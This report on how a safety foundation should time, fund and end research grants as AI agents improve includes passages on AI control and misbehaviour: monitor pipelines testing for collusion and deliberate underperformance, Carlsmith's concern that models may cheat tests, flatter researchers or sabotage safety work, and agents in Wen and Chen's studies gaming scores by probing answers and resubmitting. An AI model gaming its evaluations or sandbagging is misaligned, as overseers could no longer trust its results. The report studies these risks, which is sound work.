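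Tools for checking proofs become more useful as models write more proofs. ARIA, for example, originally budgeted £14.2 million for its software platform. But a coding model may soon be able to build a similar tool in days, or users may all settle on another one, such as Lean. Trust in a checker would take longer to replace, because it comes from independent experts spending years trying to break it.

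Documented research practice helps agents avoid repeating old mistakes. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues' agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with a survey of earlier methods and 20.7% without it, though each figure comes from a single run. But not every document is worth paying for. Chen and colleagues also tested human research ideas, which didn't help their agents and would have cost up to about $34,000 at the $150 an hour the team paid.

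AI agents also record their own failures by default, as Wen and colleagues point out, so records of human projects are more likely to disappear without a grant. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using the notes, code and meeting records of finished projects to test agents. An agent would take over a project partway through, and researchers would compare its work with what people had done.

Trained users can get more out of a better model and are more likely to notice its mistakes. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $42,000 would pay for seven grid engineers, at $150 an hour, to spend a week each learning to review AI-written specifications. Learning how to find a missing condition in a specification should stay useful for longer than learning to use one company's product, which might require another course a year later.

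Institutions also need time to prepare. ARIA's grants to its first applications teams also paid for research into what users needed. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) warn that a policy designed for today's models will take effect only after newer models have replaced them. They recommend deciding in advance how to respond to specific capabilities. For example, the utility could agree now to install AI-written control software once an approved checker accepts the proof and two engineers have signed the specification.

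Computing power is the easiest complement to buy, and the same amount of it achieves more as models improve. Wen and colleagues' experiment cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent work, which even a small foundation could afford. A funder shouldn't buy much in advance, because prices fall quickly. Companies also give some computing power away, as Anthropic has done for open-source security.

### Pipelines for models that don't exist yet

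Some complements are worth more when a team combines them into a working procedure. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes two ways of automating safety work. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries out more and more of its steps. For example, people might decide which threats matter while agents build thousands of realistic situations to test for them. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas. At the time, Hobbhahn thought models were ready for many pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about research.

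He wants safety teams to build pipelines that improve on the day a new model comes out, as the code editor Cursor does. One of his examples is a monitor, a model that watches another model's actions for signs of harm. Before the new model arrives, the team prepares:

- tests of whether it would collude with the model it has to watch;
- a way to detect whether it deliberately does badly on tests;
- tests for serious misalignment;
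- automated procedures, such as searching for weaknesses in other models, in which it can go to work.

When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and can start using it straight away if it passes.

Hobbhahn expects AI that matches the best human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks it is worthwhile, because a head start of a few months or years would let each generation of AI help make the next one safer. However good the models are, some of the preparation can also take months or years, such as improving physical security, changing an organisation's habits or persuading a company to use scarce computing power on a safety method.

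Wen and colleagues' early trials suggest not fixing too much of a pipeline in advance. They gave their agents a set sequence of steps: propose an idea, plan, write code, run a small test, train, analyse. The agents did worse with this sequence than without one, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had done a quick check of whether an idea made sense. The tests, data and permissions in a pipeline are therefore more likely to remain useful over several generations of models than the instructions for doing the work.

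Hobbhahn also sketches an imaginary organisation that would automate one safety task for $2.5 million. It would spend $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on computing power for experiments and $400,000 on a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. The funder then pays for larger runs if safety improves predictably with spending, and otherwise closes the organisation or tries again with a similar budget.

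The stopping rule is the best part of this proposal, but it suits only methods that can make good use of a lot of computing power. It is still uncertain which safety methods can. Hobbhahn's most promising candidate is training a monitor against a model that keeps learning to evade it.

One commenter on the post thought the infrastructure for automated safety research could take more than two years to set up. A pipeline that takes that long has the same problem as the university's proof-writing model. The foundation could instead pay for a small pipeline that gives a new model the utility's specifications, runs its attempted proofs through the checker and returns the results to the model. The utility could use it both to write proofs and to test each new model.

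### Work that needs calendar time

In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023), safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues against leaving most safety research until powerful AI is nearly here. He accepts that some work has to wait, such as analysing the code of a system that nobody has written yet. Researchers will also know more by then about how such systems work. But they will be short of time, and extra workers can't speed up everything.

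He thinks new concepts may take years to develop, and experts may take years more to agree on them, especially if the ideas are counterintuitive. Teams need time to build and debug complex tools, and new staff need time to learn the subject. Early results can also influence which kind of AI developers build, and it will be hard for a safer alternative to catch up once another approach is nearly finished.

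Some of these arguments are weaker than they were in 2023. AI agents can now write and debug much of the software, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that hard theoretical research can move quickly when a computer can check it. Formalising the proof took only 17 hours, but Gusev and Bernal Neira report that mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page result later that month. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for training people, reaching agreement and persuading institutions to change. It still applies to concepts that computers can't check, too.

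### Unfinished research as instructions for AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) defends theoretical work that people have no hope of finishing before AI takes over the research. An unfinished agenda can direct an AI researcher to a problem it might otherwise neglect. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what matters. The post's examples include decision theory and the foundations of agency, which may have no practical use for decades if only humans work on them.

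Some commenters objected that an AI company's leaders might never assign agents to an agenda they don't respect. Others replied that outside researchers can direct publicly sold models themselves, which works as long as companies keep selling their best ones. Another commenter guessed that short timelines still reduce the value of such research about tenfold, because the same people could be working on current systems or policy. Commenters also warned that a mistaken agenda could do harm by misdirecting a great deal of AI labour.

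Chen and colleagues' experiments count somewhat against the argument, but the human ideas they tested took at most a day to write. A theoretical agenda might contribute more by defining a problem that has no benchmark yet. Wen and colleagues found that detailed ideas Claude had generated in advance led to much worse results than vague directions. A funder should probably ask for a clear problem, a record of failed approaches and a way to recognise success, and let the agents plan the work.

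### Two models of human and AI work

The value of human research today also depends on how it combines with later AI research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two simple models. In the additive model, people do some of the necessary research, AI does the rest, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so a better understanding of the subject makes all of that work more useful.

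Suppose people complete 100 units of research before AI takes over the research, and AI then completes 1,000. In the additive model, the total is h + a, where h is the human work and a is the AI's work. In the multiplicative model, the total is u × a, where u measures how well people direct and judge the work and equals 1 without a grant. A grant improves either h or u by 10%.

| | Additive: h + a | Multiplicative: u × a |
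|---|---|---|
| Without the grant | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 | 1.0 × 1,000 = 1,000 |
| With the grant | 110 + 1,000 = 1,110 | 1.1 × 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Without the grant, if AI does ten times as much | 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 | 1.0 × 10,000 = 10,000 |
| With the grant, if AI does ten times as much | 110 + 10,000 = 10,110 | 1.1 × 10,000 = 11,000 |

In the additive model, the grant adds 10 units no matter how much work AI does. In the multiplicative model, it adds 100 units, or 1,000 if AI does ten times as much. A funder who believes the additive model will tend to save money for AI labour, while one who believes the multiplicative model will want to train experts now.

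One commenter accepted that oversight would be the bottleneck but disagreed about the remedy. A researcher could study one problem to become a better supervisor, or could develop methods that let people safely use a stronger model. If such a method let people use a model that did 30% more, the total would rise from 1,000 to 1,300, and researchers on every other problem would benefit too. Another participant objected that nobody can measure whether the stronger model is equally safe. The commenter replied that experts would probably disagree less about the risk of a particular model in a particular use than about AI risk in general.

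The value of human direction probably varies between tasks and may be falling for some. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents progressed faster and reached a higher final score when each started from a different, vaguely worded direction. Chen and colleagues, who used a newer model on other problems, gave five agents different human ideas and saw no benefit. Both studies gave the agents a score to optimise. Where no score exists, someone still has to judge the work, and human understanding is more likely to multiply the value of the work.

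### Research that people can't judge

Even if models could do safety research as well as the best people, they might not produce much good safety research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains that people have to be able to tell good research from bad, both to train the models and to decide which results to use. A model whose work people can't evaluate might cheat on its tests or tell researchers what they want to hear. It might also produce sound research that its readers don't know how to interpret.

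Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. The first improves a number, such as a benchmark score. People judge the second, which he calls normal science, by experiments, predictions or mathematical proofs, and they have a fairly good record of doing so. They can judge the third, conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy, and experts often still disagree. Much alignment research is normal science, but choosing an overall safety strategy or deciding which threats matter is largely conceptual.

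People can also judge a result by how it came about. A scientist may trust a colleague's work partly because the colleague has been honest and careful before. This is harder with a model, which may behave differently on tasks that people can't check. Dividing a hard question into easier ones helps only up to a point. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge a new result in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

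Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors may be harder to spot in research done by AI than in research done by humans, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Models can also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a deception test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

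Results from similar models may also fail together. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a new AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Funding a hundred more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce that risk.

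### Will other fields solve the evaluation problem?

Carlsmith himself replies that companies that want AI to find cures for cancer or design better AI also need to know whether its work is any good. They have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation, and until evaluation improves, the same difficulty will slow their own capabilities research. The methods they develop should help safety researchers too. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* also argues that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields, though it accepts that capabilities research may be easier to automate.

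Carlsmith sees several limits to this reply. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm. A useless drug can fail in a trial, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release an AI that it can't control. Solutions from other fields might also come too late if companies automate AI research well before biology or physics. And methods from experimental science may not help much with conceptual questions. Success in other fields would be even less reassuring if models deliberately sabotaged safety research, because they could still do good work elsewhere.

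Carlsmith remains fairly optimistic. He thinks people could first automate the safety research they can test, then use that automation to run many experiments on ways of evaluating the rest. This would work best if building the first trustworthy AI researchers didn't require major conceptual advances. He thinks it probably won't, but he isn't sure.

Funders can pay for some of those experiments now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can grade to see which kinds of AI assistance help non-experts reach the right answer. They also propose hiding errors in research papers and asking another team to find them with AI help. Companies have a reason to develop general methods such as these, so a grant is most likely to add something if it focuses on conceptual safety questions.

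### What AI safety researchers achieved in 2026

Wen and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. People may one day face a similar problem with AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

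Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked far more hours in total than the two people, but they cost much less per hour, at $22.

The result transferred only partly. The best method worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another strong method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model at Anthropic, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In one case they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find the correct one. Chen and colleagues later caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

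Agents did much worse without a score to optimise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors clearly rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

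AI reviewers had told the agents about many of the same faults. The agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments, and they left more than half their credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made nearly all the same mistakes. But two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had done the work, and stronger models have come out since. The study is better evidence that more computing power wouldn't have helped these agents than that later models will fail.

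Gusev and Bernal Neira had a more encouraging experience in optimisation theory and physical science. They gave groups of agents a subject but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs that would take the two researchers at least several months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they couldn't vouch for the rest. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

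Open-source maintainers have much the same problem with flaws found by AI. A foundation that pays for agents to produce safety research should therefore budget for reviewers from the start. If the agents write 40 papers a month and the reviewers can check five, doubling spending on agents only adds to the backlog.

### Where the two sides would spend the money

Some people would leave most safety research to later AI, while others want much more of it done now, but both groups should agree on many grants. Benchmarks, evaluation methods, clear descriptions of open problems and trained reviewers are useful whether people or AI do most of the research. Pipelines that accept new models are useful too, if a team can build them quickly. Neither group has much reason to pay for a year of routine engineering that agents will soon do cheaply, unless somebody needs the result before then.

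Funders with different expectations of AI would disagree most about long theoretical projects. A funder who expects AI to choose and judge research well would save most of that money for AI labour, while one who expects people to remain responsible for those judgments would pay a theorist now, even if the theory will be far from finished when AI takes over the research. They would also disagree about paying people to become experts in a single safety problem.

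A funder could test part of this disagreement with a small grant. A theorist would spend six months writing up an agenda, including its definitions, failed approaches and open questions. Some agents would then work on the problem with the agenda and others without it, and independent experts would judge the results without knowing which agents had used it. If the agenda made no difference, the funder would have a reason not to renew the grant. If the experts couldn't agree on which results were better, the funder would have learned that funding was needed more for evaluation than for theory.

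## Working through a decision and ending a programme well

In December 2026 the foundation must decide on three requests. The amounts and probabilities are illustrative. The foundation assumes that each pound it doesn't spend on these projects would do a net 20p of good elsewhere.

The university team asks for £3 million over three years. About £2.1 million would pay for fine-tuning a proof-writing model and building its scaffold, and £0.9 million for writing specifications of power-grid software. General models will probably be able to write the proofs too, most likely between 2028 and 2031. The team would deliver its model in January 2030, which gives an expected head start over general models of 5.6 months after allowing for the utility's approval process. The team's model has a 60% chance of working, which reduces the expected head start to 3.4 months. If the tool saves £100,000 of engineers'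 time a month, that head start is worth £0.34 million. The foundation values the specifications at £1.4 million because they would help whichever prover the utility uses.

A group of philosophers and safety researchers wants £600,000 for 300 written arguments that an AI system is safe to release, some with a planted fault. Models could draft the arguments, but people have to grade them, and the group would have three experts grade each one. Companies and safety institutes could then test whether a model can judge such arguments before they let it review real ones.

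METR recently had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. The proposed test would therefore still have something to measure, though METR or an AI company might publish a similar one first. The group would deliver its test in June 2027. The foundation estimates a 30% chance that somebody else will have published an equivalent by then, a 30% chance that somebody will publish one in December 2027, and a 40% chance that nobody will while the test is still useful. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start saturating a related benchmark around August 2027. The foundation hopes that the planted faults will keep this test useful until June 2028, so the expected head start is 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.6 months. The foundation values each month of head start at £80,000. A company might train on the grades and get a model that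 is better at defending unsafe systems, so the group would keep most of the arguments private.

The foundation has also paid for the first year of an AI forecasting service for a government's AI policy unit, and the developers need another £500,000 to finish it in December 2027. The best bots already do about as well as professional forecasters, so the government could probably buy a service by September 2027, when it would complete procurement. If security rules delay the purchase until June 2028, which the foundation thinks is 20% likely, the project would have a six-month head start. The expected head start is therefore 1.2 months, and each month is worth £60,000.

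The government would still have to choose its supplier carefully. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus chart that showed AI still far behind the professionals in May. The policy unit could compare a few commercial bots on its own questions about the next three months. It shouldn't use old questions, because the answers may be in the models' training data.

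| | Proof-writing model | Graded safety arguments | Forecasting service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must provide | Specifications | Expert grades | Officials' questions |
| Likely default date | 2028 to 2031 | 2027, or never | September 2027 to June 2028 |
| Expected head start | 3.4 months | 6.6 months | 1.2 months |
| Direction of effect | Protective, little spillover | Protective, some risk of misuse | Mildly helpful |
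| Value of the head start | £0.34m | £0.53m | £0.07m |
| Lasting value | £1.40m | £0.25m | £0.08m |
| Remaining cost | £3.00m | £0.60m | £0.50m |
| Spillover harm | £0.05m | £0.03m | £0 |
| Net value of other uses | £0.60m | £0.12m | £0.10m |
| Balance | −£1.91m | +£0.03m | −£0.45m |
| Verdict | Redirect | Fund in stages | Stop |

The university's specifications are worth funding on their own, with a gain of 1.40 − 0.90 − 0.18 = £0.32 million. The model would be worth its cost only if a month of head start were worth about £760,000. The foundation should pay for the specifications and turn down the model, unless the team can name a likely attack that early proofs would prevent.

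The safety arguments barely break even. If models saturate the test in August 2027, the expected head start falls to 1.4 months and the balance to about −£0.39 million. The foundation can pay £200,000 for the first 100 arguments and test the best models on them. It should pay for the rest only if the experts broadly agree with one another and the models agree with the experts clearly less than the experts agree among themselves.

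The forecasting service would need a head start of almost nine months to justify its remaining cost. The money the foundation has already spent does not affect this figure.

### Stopping rules

Suppose the foundation's board had funded the proof-writing model anyway. The grant agreement could then include a rule like this:

- **Test:** 50 unpublished proof tasks about the utility's control code.
- **Threshold:** a general model that the utility may use proves at least 40 of them, at under $50 each.
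- **Review dates:** two weeks after each major model release, with a fuller review every quarter.
- **Authority:** a named programme officer outside the team can stop work on the model without a board vote.

Naming the person in advance avoids the problem at ARIA, where programme director Dalrymple didn't realise at first that cancelling the selection was an option.

With only 50 tasks, a model can pass by luck. A model with a true success rate of 75% has a 26% chance of passing by proving 40 or more. Requiring it to pass on a second set of 50 lowers that chance to 7%. But a model with a true success rate of 85% would then fail at least one of the two sets 23% of the time, so the second set would sometimes delay a justified stop.

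A yearly review is too slow, because time horizons grow about tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate. In January the team's proofs could be four times as long as the best model's time horizon, and by the next January that horizon could be two and a half times as long as the proofs.

More frequent reviews also cost more. *Administration Costs in the Management of Research Funds* (2016) argues that a funder can raise the success rate of individual projects by spending more on oversight, but that doing so harms its portfolio as a whole. Suppose the team spends £1 million a year, each review costs £20,000, and a general model passes the test after about two years. On average, the team will keep working for half a review interval after the model passes.

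| Time between reviews | Growth in time horizon | Average spending after a model passes | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 times | £500,000 | £40,000 | £540,000 |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | £250,000 | £80,000 | £330,000 |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | £125,000 | £160,000 | £285,000 |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | £42,000 | £480,000 | £522,000 |

Quarterly reviews are cheapest here. If an automated test cut the cost of a review to £2,000, monthly checks would be cheaper, at a total of £90,000. The example rule therefore combines a quick test after each release with a longer review each quarter. The graded arguments have no comparable doubling time, so the foundation can review them after the first 100.

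### What agencies have learned from ending projects

The best data on early termination come from ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal records to study how staff managed projects after funding them. Staff could abandon a project or change its budget or timeline. The paper treats these choices as real options, which are rights, but not obligations, to change an investment later.

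Goldstein and Kearney found that staff modified projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects with a reduced budget or shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than others of similar final size. This suggests that staff cut the weaker projects, but the cuts may also have reduced output, and a descriptive study can't easily separate the two. They conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive if the agency also takes large risks when it selects projects.

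The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) gives more detail from earlier work by the same two researchers. ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, about 6%. On average, it extended projects by half a year and added $0.2 million to their budgets, compared with an average award of $2.3 million. So even an agency known for hands-on management extended projects far more often than it ended them early.

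ARPA-E's staff rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter. Nearly all the projects they ended were red at the time, but about a third of red projects improved by the next quarter, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row. A rule that ended every project after one or two red quarters would have stopped some that later finished successfully. An automatic rule makes more sense when a general model passes the funder's test, because a model that can do the work will rarely lose that ability, though its owner could withdraw it or raise the price.

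At least 45% of ARPA-E projects had a milestone added or removed. Such changes are reasonable when researchers learn that a target was too hard or too easy. The university team should likewise be able to renegotiate its own milestones, but not the test that the foundation runs on general models.

US law also gives ARPA-E's programme directors the authority and the duty to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies. The duty matters because a programme officer with only the authority may put off an unpleasant conversation.

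This evidence is limited because the studies share authors and data, and because ARPA-E mostly ended projects for missing milestones, not because somebody else had overtaken them. Grist reports a later National Academies finding that projects ARPA-E funded were much more likely to get patents and further investment than those it rejected, but this doesn't show how much early termination contributed. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), someone who helped set up ARPA-H, a similar agency for health, recalls discovering how little anybody knew about what makes such agencies work.

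DRACO, a nuclear rocket engine that DARPA began developing in 2020, is a closer parallel to default supply. Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025) quotes the agency's deputy director, Rob McHenry, on why the project ended. DARPA planned the engine before SpaceX sharply reduced launch costs. Once operators could launch extra fuel cheaply, a more efficient engine no longer seemed worth its huge development cost. Newer analysis also favoured a different nuclear technology. DARPA was partly relying on a forecast, because further savings depended on SpaceX's Starship, which had succeeded in only four of nine tests. NASA, DARPA's partner, had also removed the project from its budget request, so cheaper launches may not be the whole explanation.

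DARPA also has a simpler way of ending programmes. The National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) explains that a programme typically lasts three to five years and generally stops at its planned end. Staff who want to continue in the same area must justify a new programme, and earlier spending doesn't count in its favour. A safety funder could likewise let every grant lapse unless somebody makes the case for renewing it.

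DARPA ends some programmes early, including Liberty Lifter, a giant cargo seaplane. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, explained that cancellation at a conference. He said that about 70% of the agency's programmes don't meet their metrics and that he encourages staff to end their own when an idea can't progress, Aerospace America reports.

Strict reviews don't suit every kind of research. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) recommends the ARPA approach for work with measurable goals. It also cites evidence that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who were free to change direction, published more high-impact papers than similar scientists with government grants for predefined projects. A quarterly pass-or-fail test would probably do more harm than good to a theorist trying to define a new problem.

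### Reducing the costs of stopping

Cancelling a call for proposals wastes applicants' work. The teams in ARIA's first phase may have put as much as 35 months of staff time into their proposals, but they were paid, with about £200,000 available per team. ARIA offered teams that missed the first deadline a meeting but no funding. It suggested that the full application, which could run to 50 pages, include letters from people who would join if the team won, so the cancellation affected those people too.

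A funder can reduce this waste by asking all applicants for two or three pages and paying a few shortlisted teams to write full proposals. It should also say in the call what would make it cancel the programme. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody if no team inspired enough confidence, but applicants could reasonably have taken this as a warning about their own proposals rather than about progress at AI companies.

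Short phases make later stops easier to expect. Defense Daily's *AeroVironment Cut From DARPA’s Maritime Drone Program* reports that DARPA dropped AeroVironment from a drone programme by not selecting it for the third phase. The company lost future work, but DARPA didn't have to break an existing contract. But phases shouldn't be so short that good people refuse to join.

Vague termination clauses can damage trust. The US energy department included a right to terminate "for convenience" in many clean-energy awards, largely because it had always done so in research grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* argues that this gave an "easy kill switch" to an administration looking for grounds to cancel projects. Some staff had strongly objected to the clause. A safety funder that names a specific test for ending a grant gives grantees a better idea of when they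 might lose funding, and makes it harder for a new board to stop a project for unrelated reasons.

Stopping also breaks up teams whose skills may be hard to replace. The funder can use part of the grant to let the team finish whatever will stay useful. DARPA did something similar when it ended Liberty Lifter and turned to passing on what it had learned about the design (Everstine, *DARPA Ends Liberty Lifter Program*). Of the £500,000 that the forecasting service still needs, the foundation might spend £40,000 on finishing a set of questions for officials and £85,000 on three months' notice pay. It would still save £375,000, and the developers would have time to find other work.

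Conversion can also become a way to avoid stopping. In 2009 DARPA gave Orbital Sciences a one-year, $75 million contract for System F6, a plan to divide a satellite's functions among several spacecraft. It later ended that contract and spread the work among small companies and universities, with nobody in charge of putting the parts together. SpaceNews reports that a new office head, who couldn't explain this arrangement, reviewed his projects and cancelled System F6. Any converted grant should therefore have its own budget, end date and justification.

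Funders shouldn't count on new staff to make such decisions, though. About 70% of ARPA-E projects changed programme director at least once, and the National Academies found no significant link between these changes and early termination.

### Recognising a mistake

A funder that stops a project never sees what the team would have built, so it should keep running the test afterwards. If no general model passes by the expected date, the capability is late. It may also exist only inside an AI company, or be sold on terms the utility can't accept. For example, a model that proves everything at $500 per task is too expensive for a utility that can pay $50. If utilities still write proofs by hand a year later, that is another sign the foundation stopped too early.

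One capability arriving late doesn't prove that the decision to stop building it was wrong. If the foundation stops ten projects, each time giving default supply an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date, it should expect about two to be late. If the cases were independent, five or more would be late only about 3% of the time, so that result would suggest overconfidence. But a general slowdown in AI would delay many capabilities at once, so the foundation should be slower to blame its own judgment if all the late cases fall in the same year.

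The clearest sign that a funder is stopping too late is that grantees keep replacing their own work with the newest model. The university team might report that its success rate had risen from 50% to 75%, when nearly all the gain came from switching to a new general model. The foundation can check by running that model with and without the team's fine-tuning and scaffold, on the same tasks and at the same cost. If the team's additions raised the success rate by 20 percentage points in January, 8 in April and 2 in July, the utility will soon lose little by using the general model alone.

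Switching models isn't a bad sign in itself, since a good pipeline should make it easy. The grant may still be worthwhile if what remains after the switch is a set of specifications and a checker that the utility uses every week, but if little more than a few prompts and a monthly bill for somebody else's model remains, the foundation should already have ended the grant.
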